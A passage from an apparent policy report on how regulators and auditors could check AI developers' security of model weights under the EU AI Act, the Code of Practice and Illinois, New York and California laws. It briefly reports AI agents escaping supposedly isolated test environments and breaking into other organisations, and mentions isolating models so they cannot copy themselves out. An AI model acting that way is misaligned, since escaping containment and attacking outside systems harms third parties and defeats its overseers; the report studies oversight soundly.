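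The duty covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission is reviewing that threshold, and it can also designate models below it. An open licence does not exempt a developer from the systemic-risk rules, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

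The duty appears to reach most internal copies too. Under Commission guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model's life starts with its main training run and includes every later version the provider makes from it. A "helpful-only" version on a research server should therefore fall under the same duty as the public model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to some models a company uses only internally, for example in processes essential to a service it sells. The duty is least certain for a model that a developer keeps purely for research and never intends to release.

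### The Code of Practice's security measures

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Its security measures are in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

A company that signs the chapter first sets a "security goal", a statement of the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do. The chapter does not prescribe one of RAND's security levels, but a developer might choose one. In METR's example framework, an imaginary company commits to SL3 before it develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. METR offers this as sample wording and does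 not claim that SL3 would be sufficient.

Under the Code, each company describes the attackers it aims to stop, whereas the NRC describes them for nuclear plants. An auditor could therefore find that two companies had both met their goals even though only one was trying to stop foreign intelligence agencies. The auditor would have to assess each company's goal before assessing its defences.

The chapter then lists measures to meet the goal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlights the registry of stored copies, the ban on unauthorised copying and the inspection of sites. The table gives the main measures for unreleased weights, with tests an auditor could use.

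| Area | What the company should do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | Keep a secure registry of all devices and locations that hold weights | Search storage systems for weight files and compare the results with the registry |
| Copying | Raise an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage | Copy a harmless file marked as weights and wait for the alert |
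| Encryption | Encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only into temporary memory | Check settings and look for unencrypted files |
| Access control | Authorise only the people and software that need access, and review the list at least every six months | Compare the list with the permissions in force; check the dates of past reviews |
| Interfaces | Make weights hard to extract, for example by limiting the rate of output | Attempt a transfer faster than the company's own limit |
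| Buildings | Restrict entry to data centres and inspect them regularly for unauthorised people and devices | Visit, and match entry records with the list of authorised staff |
| Insiders | Check the backgrounds of people who could reach the weights; isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out | Sample personnel records; try to connect to the internet from an isolated environment |
| Assurance | Commission outside security reviews and attack exercises, as appropriate | Read the reports and check that the company fixed what they found |

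The registry would give an auditor the inventory of copies they need, and it is a firmer requirement than the health data rule's provision on tracking hardware. The six-month access review is as easy to check as the fixed intervals in NERC's standards.

An auditor should test some measures, such as isolation, rather than read about them. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. A desk audit could have found a sound isolation policy and missed the connection, which an engineer would have found by trying to open an outside web page from one of those environments.

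Other measures are too vague for a clear finding. The chapter sets no maximum rate for data leaving an interface and no interval for inspecting buildings. Outside reviews and attack exercises are needed only "as appropriate", so a company that commissioned neither could argue that its risks did not call for them. A company may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, much as a US hospital can with an "addressable" specification. An auditor can still check whether the company recorded its reasons and whether the alternative works, but two auditors might reach different conclusions.

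The chapter is uneven on logging, contingency planning and deletion. It calls for intrusion detection on all networks and devices, and for a security team to handle the alerts. NERC's grid standards specify which events to log and how long to keep the logs, but the chapter does not. The team is also supposed to respond to breaches and recover from them, but the chapter does not require a company to rehearse restoring its weights from a backup.

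A company that signs the chapter must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, so a deletion record is also evidence that the duty has ended. The chapter does not explain how a company should prove that it has deleted every copy. An auditor could ask for proof of destruction for each entry in the registry, but this would miss any copy that staff never registered.

The security commitment also stops applying once a model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little from stealing it. But developers can dispute which of two models is more capable, especially if the closed one is weaker in general but stronger in a dangerous specialty such as cyberattacks. An auditor would need to see the comparison before accepting that the commitment no longer applied.

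Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign the Code at all. A provider that has not signed must still meet the duty in Article 55 and show in some other way that its security is adequate. Its auditor would have no agreed list of measures and would first have to settle with the company what to check.

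### What the Commission can demand

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What it could provide in a security audit |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | When it needs them to assess compliance | Policies, the registry of copies, review records, log extracts |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, possibly including its weights and the servers that host it |
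| Request measures (Article 93) | Depends on the measure | Repairs, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Impose fines (Article 101) | After a breach of the Act, a misleading answer or a refusal of access | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

None of these powers requires an incident. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office can request the documents that the Act obliges a provider to write and "any additional information" needed to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, since the office cannot judge a provider without reliable information. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can also evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states.

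Article 93, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. This power does not extend to the security duty, which is in Article 55. The Commission can also request mitigation after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. If documents alone showed that a developer had no registry of its weights, the Commission could fine it for breaching the Act but might have to carry out an evaluation before ordering it to create one.

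The US health data regulator has a similar problem, since it can collect a penalty but cannot compel a repair. The Commission is in a stronger position because it can impose far larger fines and make a company's own commitments legally binding. A developer facing a fine therefore has a reason to offer repairs. Edwin Weijdema of the data protection company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

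The Commission's most severe measure is to restrict, withdraw or recall models, which a spokesman said on 11 September 2026 it could do in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Withdrawal stops customers from using a dangerous model, but the weights remain on the developer's servers, where a thief can still copy them. The threat of withdrawal therefore protects weights only if it persuades the developer to improve its defences.

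### Logs, premises and deletion records

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how officials may evaluate an AI model. It allows the European Commission to request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can request as much access as the company gives its own employees, and the company must not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation.

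Officials could probably obtain access logs before an incident. They could request extracts under Article 91 and, if these left doubts, request access under Article 92 to the servers that hold the logs. But Article 92 covers the evaluation of a model, so a developer could argue that it applies to a server hosting the model but not to a data centre's door records or engineers' personnel files. Officials could reply that Article 92 expressly allows evaluations to check compliance with the Act, which includes a duty to secure physical infrastructure. No court appears to have ruled on this question.

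The Commission can request deletion records from a model provider and can fine the provider for a false answer, but the records are hard to verify. An official with access to the servers in use cannot examine a drive that the provider says it has destroyed. The Act also gives the Commission no express power to make a provider preserve its logs and records while officials decide what to request.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amendment (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), gave the AI Office the power to issue preservation orders and carry out on-site inspections for some AI systems, the products built on models. These powers cover systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. Inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The amendment did not change the powers over models themselves.

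The inspection powers therefore help with weights only indirectly. They apply only to premises in the EU, and the leading US developers keep much of their hardware elsewhere. An inspection also has to concern the system. If inspectors found evidence of badly protected weights, they might be able to use it, because the amendment limits use of the information to the purposes of the AI Act, not just the case at hand. A developer would probably contest that reading. For a planned audit of weight security, the Commission can rely on documents and remote access, but would need the developer's agreement to visit a data centre.

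Under the procedural regulation, the Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record officials' access to the model, where necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This makes sense for tests of a model's behaviour, since a developer that saw the questions could train the model to pass. But if officials have access to the weights, disabling the logs is dangerous because an intruder using the same route would leave no trace. Officials could avoid most of the risk by having the developer keep logging file reads and copies, but not their questions.

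The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. Before doing so, it must check the expert's information security and take into account any contracts with the provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. This reduces conflicts of interest but also narrows the choice of experts, since people who know how to attack an AI company's defences often do so professionally. Some US states are turning to private auditors for this work, who will draw on the same small group of experts.

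In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. In ordinary cases, a company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. That period is extended if the Commission takes investigative steps. These time limits suit disputes over past conduct better than they suit fixing a security weakness that still exists.

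### The first requests for information

Until the summer of 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but had not received access. When a journalist asked how officials would protect any access they received, the Commission's spokesman gave no specifics.

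The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The first requests more likely went out on the earlier date, because Mätzler's firm represents providers in dealings with the office and saw the process from the inside.

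Accounts also differ on how many companies had to answer questions about security. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies on their safety and security measures. Mondaq describes two sets of requests and gives the figure of more than 30 only for the set about copyright and training data. The other set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, including how companies protect models against physical, human and AI-related risks. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Fewer than 30 companies make such models, so the number that answered questions about protecting weights was probably much smaller than 30.

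Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She said the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. They may get weaknesses fixed quickly, but outsiders cannot see which ones officials raised or whether the companies fixed them.

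The requests are only partly a proactive audit. They came weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and those incidents raised the pressure on Brussels to act. But no one had reported a theft of weights, so the questions about protecting models did come before the event they are meant to prevent. The requests amount to a desk audit, in which the company answers in writing and the regulator relies on the threat of a fine for misleading answers instead of testing the company's security.

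As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a model evaluation, a formal order or a fine under these powers. Companies that follow the Code also send it their safety and security frameworks and a report on each model, according to the Commission's guidance on submissions. The model report describes the security goal and the measures for meeting it. Officials can compare that description with the replies, and inconsistencies would give them a reason to ask for logs.

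Whistleblowers can also provide evidence. The AI Office has opened a secure inbox where employees and contractors of model providers can report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An engineer could report, for example, that staff routinely skip the second approval, which no policy document would reveal. US defence contracting also relies on insiders, and rewards them when a case succeeds.

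How much the office can check depends on its staff. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125, but they also work on research, innovation policy and international cooperation, and the Commission does not appear to have published how many could audit a data centre's security. The Digital Omnibus added a requirement to give the office adequate resources, but it set no figure and left the funding subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, with Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The panel can help assess a model's capabilities, but sampling access logs and checking encryption keys requires different specialists and probably more time than part-time advisers have.

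### Internal auditors

Under the Code, companies do some of the checking themselves. Its eighth commitment requires a signatory to make someone responsible for assessing whether its handling of systemic risk is adequate, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The company decides whether to use its own employees or an outside firm for the assessment.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes internal audit as a way to meet this commitment. Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine but report to its board, so managers do not assess their own controls. Banks and listed companies have had internal audit departments for decades. AI companies already pay for security certificates and outside tests of particular models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks their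 organisational controls as a whole.

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible work into audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Weight protection, access control and logging belong to the systems audit. A safeguard built into a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, does not stop someone from copying its weights. Gomez and colleagues also expect findings about systems to stay valid for longer than findings about a model's behaviour, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models and the methods used to defeat their safeguards. Ordinary IT auditors could do much of the systems audit, which would ease the shortage of AI specialists.

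An internal audit team can see more than an outsider without spreading secrets beyond the company, but its members' careers depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists and give each of them only the access they need. The specialists could examine the most sensitive material in a closed environment, or for a limited time. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. A yearly audit could therefore miss three releases, so they suggest combining planned audits with rapid reviews and continuous checks.

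Support for the proposal comes from auditing standards and experience in other industries rather than from a trial at an AI company. Its main weakness is a lack of independence, because a founder who controls the board can also control what happens to an unwelcome report, and the Code does not require the company to send such reports to the AI Office routinely.

The Commission could ask for a company's internal audit reports under Article 91. Reports written before the request would be better evidence than answers written for the regulator, and a series of them would show whether the company fixed the weaknesses it knew about. But regular requests might make internal auditors more cautious about what they put in writing. The Commission could limit that effect by being more lenient about weaknesses a company found and fixed than about those it ignored, as grid regulators are with operators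 that report their own violations.

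## Illinois, New York and California: audits by private firms

Illinois will require frontier AI developers to undergo audits by private firms that they choose and pay, whereas the European Commission examines developers through its own officials, sometimes with outside experts. The governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. New York and California have similar safety laws that don't require audits, though some of their politicians want to add that requirement.

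### Which developers Illinois covers

The Illinois House passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) by 110 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Act defines a frontier developer as one that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

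Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford an audit, but it poorly predicts whether the company's weights are worth stealing. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model without needing an audit until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. A company that becomes a large developer after that has 90 days before the duty applies. Each developer must hire an auditor every year. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

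### A standard the developer writes

From January 2028 a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act requires the framework to cover ten topics, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The Act sets no minimum for those practices, so a developer can decide whether to defend against criminals or foreign intelligence agencies, and how strongly.

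The auditor then checks whether the developer has met these requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Suppose one developer writes that it "limits access to weights to authorised staff and monitors that access". Another promises two approvals for every read, a year of logs and a monthly search for unregistered copies. If the second developer skips one monthly search, its auditor has a deviation to report. The first developer may never search for copies and still get a report with no deviations. The audit therefore gives developers a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

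Some parts of the Act discourage vague frameworks. Developers must publish their frameworks, so customers, journalists and rival companies can see whether they are vague. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards. The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the US accounting profession's standards for this type of work require criteria that are measurable and reasonably complete. An auditor who applied those standards strictly could refuse to give an opinion on a promise to "monitor access" until the developer explained what it meant. But the Act does not require the auditor to be an accountant, and a less demanding firm could accept the promise as written.

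A developer can also lower its own standard. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that kept missing its monthly search could replace it with a yearly one. The change would be public, but no official would have to approve it.

The phrase "unreleased model weights" most naturally means weights that the company has not published, including those of a model that customers use through an online interface. But a developer might argue that it means only the weights of models that have not yet come out, which would exclude its most widely used model from the duty. The phrase "modification or transfer" covers copying, but it is less clear whether it covers an intruder who runs the model on the developer's own servers and takes nothing away.

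The Act doesn't mention access logs, backups or secure deletion, so a framework could omit all three and still describe "cybersecurity practices". The closest requirement to a contingency plan is that the developer describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The Act counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This requirement therefore doesn't oblige a developer to plan for a theft that causes neither.

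### What the auditor can examine

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The Act does not require expertise in checking encryption keys or server permissions, so a firm could qualify with a team skilled in testing models and still miss an unprotected backup.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. Access logs and approval records should count as materials. The Act does not mention interviews, visits to data centres or tests on live systems. An auditor who wanted to test whether an engineer could read the weights with only one approval would have to argue that the test was part of good auditing practice. Some developers would allow it, but others could refuse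 on the grounds that they had already handed over all the materials.

To protect its secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for a file that lists every copy of the weights, but they make the audit harder to check. If the auditor cannot keep a list of the log entries it sampled, nobody can later repeat the sample or find out whether the auditor missed an obvious warning.

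The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. The Act does not define substantial compliance. A high success rate is a fair measure for many duties, since a company that publishes 99 of 100 required summaries has substantially complied. But a thief may need only one read to steal model weights. Even if staff correctly approved 9,990 of 10,000 reads, any of the other ten could have been the theft. An auditor should therefore explain every exception before calling the result substantial compliance.

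The Act requires the audit report to include a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls as well as a finding on compliance. The assessment may be more useful than the finding, because it lets the auditor criticise a weak control even if the developer kept its promises. The report must also explain the audit's methods and the nature of the information examined, so a reader should be able to tell a review of documents from a more thorough examination.

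### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state agency responsible for emergency management and homeland security. The developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify them where it safely can.

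Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the same redactions in the version they see. Findings about weights are among the most likely to be redacted, because they describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. The attorney general might learn that the developer had "substantially complied" without learning which controls had failed. The Act gives officials no routine right to unredacted reports, but lawmakers evidently expected them to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit, since the Act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public records requests. Grid regulators and the NRC also withhold security findings from the public, but they see the findings themselves.

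The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, making false statements and not following the developer's own framework. Even for the smallest developer that must have an audit, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

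The auditor must recommend improvements where it finds material deviations, but the developer has no separate duty to carry them out. The developer could face a penalty for a deviation that breaks the framework, but not for a weakness the framework never addressed, even if the auditor described it clearly. Developers pay for the audits and, through fees, for the state's administration of the Act. Illinois has therefore avoided one problem of the health data audits, which stopped for years when the regulator ran short of money.

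### New York and California compared

Published accounts disagree about whether New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires an audit. A December 2025 account on Mondaq lists an annual audit by an independent third party. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* states that the final law leaves audits out.

The statute supports MultiState's account. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, in the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one of ten sections. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the same ten sections in the current legal code. None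 of them requires an audit. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but they do not have to hire an auditor. The Mondaq account predates the amendment, which probably explains why it differs from MultiState's.

Much of the wording in the Illinois and New York laws is modeled on California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025. The California law requires a company to follow the framework it writes, but does not specify which standards or methods the framework should contain (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Illinois audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

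| | Illinois | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Duty on unreleased weights | Describe how the developer "approaches" securing them | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" securing them | Describe how it approaches securing them |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
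| Weight theft that developers must report | Only if it results in death or injury | Only if it results in death or injury | Only if it results in death or injury |
| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that New York and California require as identical. They cover the same topics, but the words "in detail" in New York's law could give a regulator there a better argument that one sentence about monitoring access is not enough. New York has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, including extra reporting requirements. The office could use that power to ask for more information about weights, but a full audit duty would be harder to justify as a reporting rule.

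The narrow definition of an incident makes audits more important. If a foreign agency copied a model's weights and used them quietly, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone was hurt. By the time anyone could trace an injury to the stolen model, the theft might be years old. Audits are one of the few ways these laws could reveal poor weight security earlier, and only Illinois requires them.

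Two New York bills would add a yearly audit. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* (2026) dates from May, and the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026) from late July. Neither appears to have passed. The Assembly bill addresses several weaknesses in the Illinois model:

- The auditor would report where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can properly assess compliance.
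- The auditor would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and would publish the summary itself.
- State officials could inspect the unredacted report.
- From 2029 developers could use only auditors accredited by the state, which would also set the level of access they receive.

The first change would help most with the security of model weights. It would put a developer's vague promises on record as an audit finding, but it would not force the developer to adopt better security, and the developer would still write the standard.

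### California's plans for independent oversight

In September 2026, California passed two laws to develop a market for AI auditors. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for approving "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI models for risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence. As described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one, despite the article's headline.

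The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, also suggests that state law did not already require independent checks of frontier developers, because it asked officials to study whether the state should require them. Options included placing verifiers inside developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits and having outsiders verify the frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file. The order also set deadlines for the two new laws, requiring the state to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the first steps on the auditor register by 1 December 2027.

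Governor Gavin Newsom issued the order after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and attacked other organisations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order's four topics reflect those events. They include an emergency shutdown mechanism and wider reporting when developers lose control of a model, but not weight theft. On-site verifiers could still examine weight security if the state instructed them to.

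The resulting recommendations came out in November. The state would set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn those standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These changes would address the two largest gaps in the Illinois law. Much would depend on how specific the standards on weights were, and the state has not written them yet.

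The recommendations are not binding. Newsom wants lawmakers to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December.

### How federal law could affect state audits

State politicians present their laws as a response to federal inaction, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* described a lack of federal AI rules in November 2026. The federal government can act against a particular developer without an audit system. It issued its June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models after a report rather than an audit. Such action depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it.

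A federal law could copy California's. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued against this because, without strong third-party verification, officials might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The argument is particularly strong for weights, because outsiders can test a released model for bad behavior but cannot see who has permission to copy its weights.

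A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit, because the Act lets developers comply by following a federal law that the state has recognised as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of how a developer assesses catastrophic risks and reports critical incidents. This condition does not mention weight security. Another condition requires the federal law to address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Act. Illinois officials could argue that this requires audits of weight security, but the text does not say so explicitly. New York's corresponding provision covers only incident reports, so it would leave the duty to describe weight security in place.

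### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

Illinois prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still hire a different firm the next year, which gives an auditor that wants to keep the client a reason to be lenient. The Act does not limit how many years one firm can audit the same developer, or expressly prevent the firm from selling the developer other services.

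Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. METR's evaluations are voluntary, so it can't do them without the laboratories' cooperation. A legal duty to have an audit would reduce that dependence, but auditors would still depend on developers to choose them.

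The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in India. The state of Gujarat required industrial plants with high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

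Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions.

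The researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, so the difference in reporting is strong evidence that the new system caused the improvement. It is harder to tell which part of the system had the largest effect, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements all began together. A state that copied only the central payment might get a smaller effect.

The experiment also depended on conditions that are hard to reproduce with AI developers. A second team can measure the same chimney and compare its reading with the first, but two competent auditors may disagree about whether access to weights is secure. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a few companies meet the Illinois thresholds. Assigning auditors at random would do less to keep them independent if only three firms were qualified and each already worked for most of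 the developers. Repeat checks would be easier to adopt, since a state could have a second firm re-examine part of an access log, or look for copies of the weights that the developer's inventory omits, and compare the results with the first firm's report.

Payment card security is a closer technical comparison. Card companies such as Visa require businesses that handle large numbers of cards to meet a common security standard. Many of these businesses hire an approved assessor each year to check that they do. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, thieves installed malicious software on its systems and stole about 40 million card numbers. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments, passed in April 2008, when intruders were already inside its corporate network. The intruders later reached its payment systems and took data on more than 100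 million cards.

Visa maintained in 2009 that no company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. If so, either security had slipped soon after the assessment or the assessor had missed something. Either way, customers who relied on the certificate were exposed. Two well-known failures are not enough to estimate how often assessors make mistakes, because companies that pass and avoid a breach attract no attention. They also don't prove that payment was the cause, since an honest assessor with a few weeks and a sample of systems could have missed the same intruders.

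California's November recommendations come closest to the Gujarat design. According to CalMatters, they suggest that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, and that the state be able to revoke the licences of auditors that are not independent or competent enough. New York's Assembly bill would still let developers choose their auditor, but only from accredited firms, and would let the state bar an auditor's employees from moving straight to a frontier developer. People in this small field do change employers, as the notes to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting Senate Bill 53 into practice, show. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services.

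### Industry objections and the replies to them

The technology industry's most common complaint about state AI laws is that they force companies to follow a patchwork of different rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by AI investors and executives, made this argument against the RAISE Act in 2025. Levi and colleagues also describe the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. The complaint is stronger for audits than for the frameworks, since one well-written framework could satisfy all three states. If New York and California add their own audit duties, a developer could face three sets of audit rules, and perhaps three auditors asking for the same logs. States could avoid most of this duplication by accepting each other's audits, but the Illinois provision on equivalent rules covers only federal rules.

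Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier developer well. *Trust but Verify* notes that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave the public exposed. Illinois lets each developer write its own technical standard, so its law should not become outdated quickly, but a developer can pass with weak security. Weight protection is also not too new to regulate, because auditors have decades of experience with access control, logging and encryption in banks and hospitals, though the best defences against foreign intelligence agencies remain disputed.

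Developers can also object that an auditor is one more way for secrets to leak. If developers use every restriction the Illinois law allows, the risk of a leak should be small, and the greater danger is that the restrictions prevent the auditor from working properly.

A shortage of qualified auditors is a more practical problem. Assessors for US defence contractors were still scarce five years after their certification programme began, but they had tens of thousands of companies to certify, while Illinois needs only enough auditors for a handful of developers. The range of skills will be hard to find, because an auditor needs specialists in model safety to qualify under the Act and security engineers to examine the weights. Illinois has until January 2028, and its law does not assign any official to approve the firms that apply.

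## What outsiders have examined at AI companies so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published lists of the controls that protect their model weights and shown confidential material to outside researchers. Those researchers have mostly studied how AI models behave. No outsider appears to have published a test of whether either company's controls on weights work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

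Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes ten controls for models under "ASL-3", the stricter of the company's two sets of safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, gives a shorter list. The document is also OpenAI's framework under California law and a public summary of the framework it uses for the EU Code of Practice.

| Topic | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 | What outsiders cannot tell |
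|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | A second employee approves requests; privileged cloud sessions need a new login every hour | Multifactor authentication; approval by more than one person | How many people have standing access, and how often staff bypass the rule |
| Outbound data | Limits on transfer rates from sensitive environments | Restricted by default where models run; rate limits on interfaces to weights | The limits themselves |
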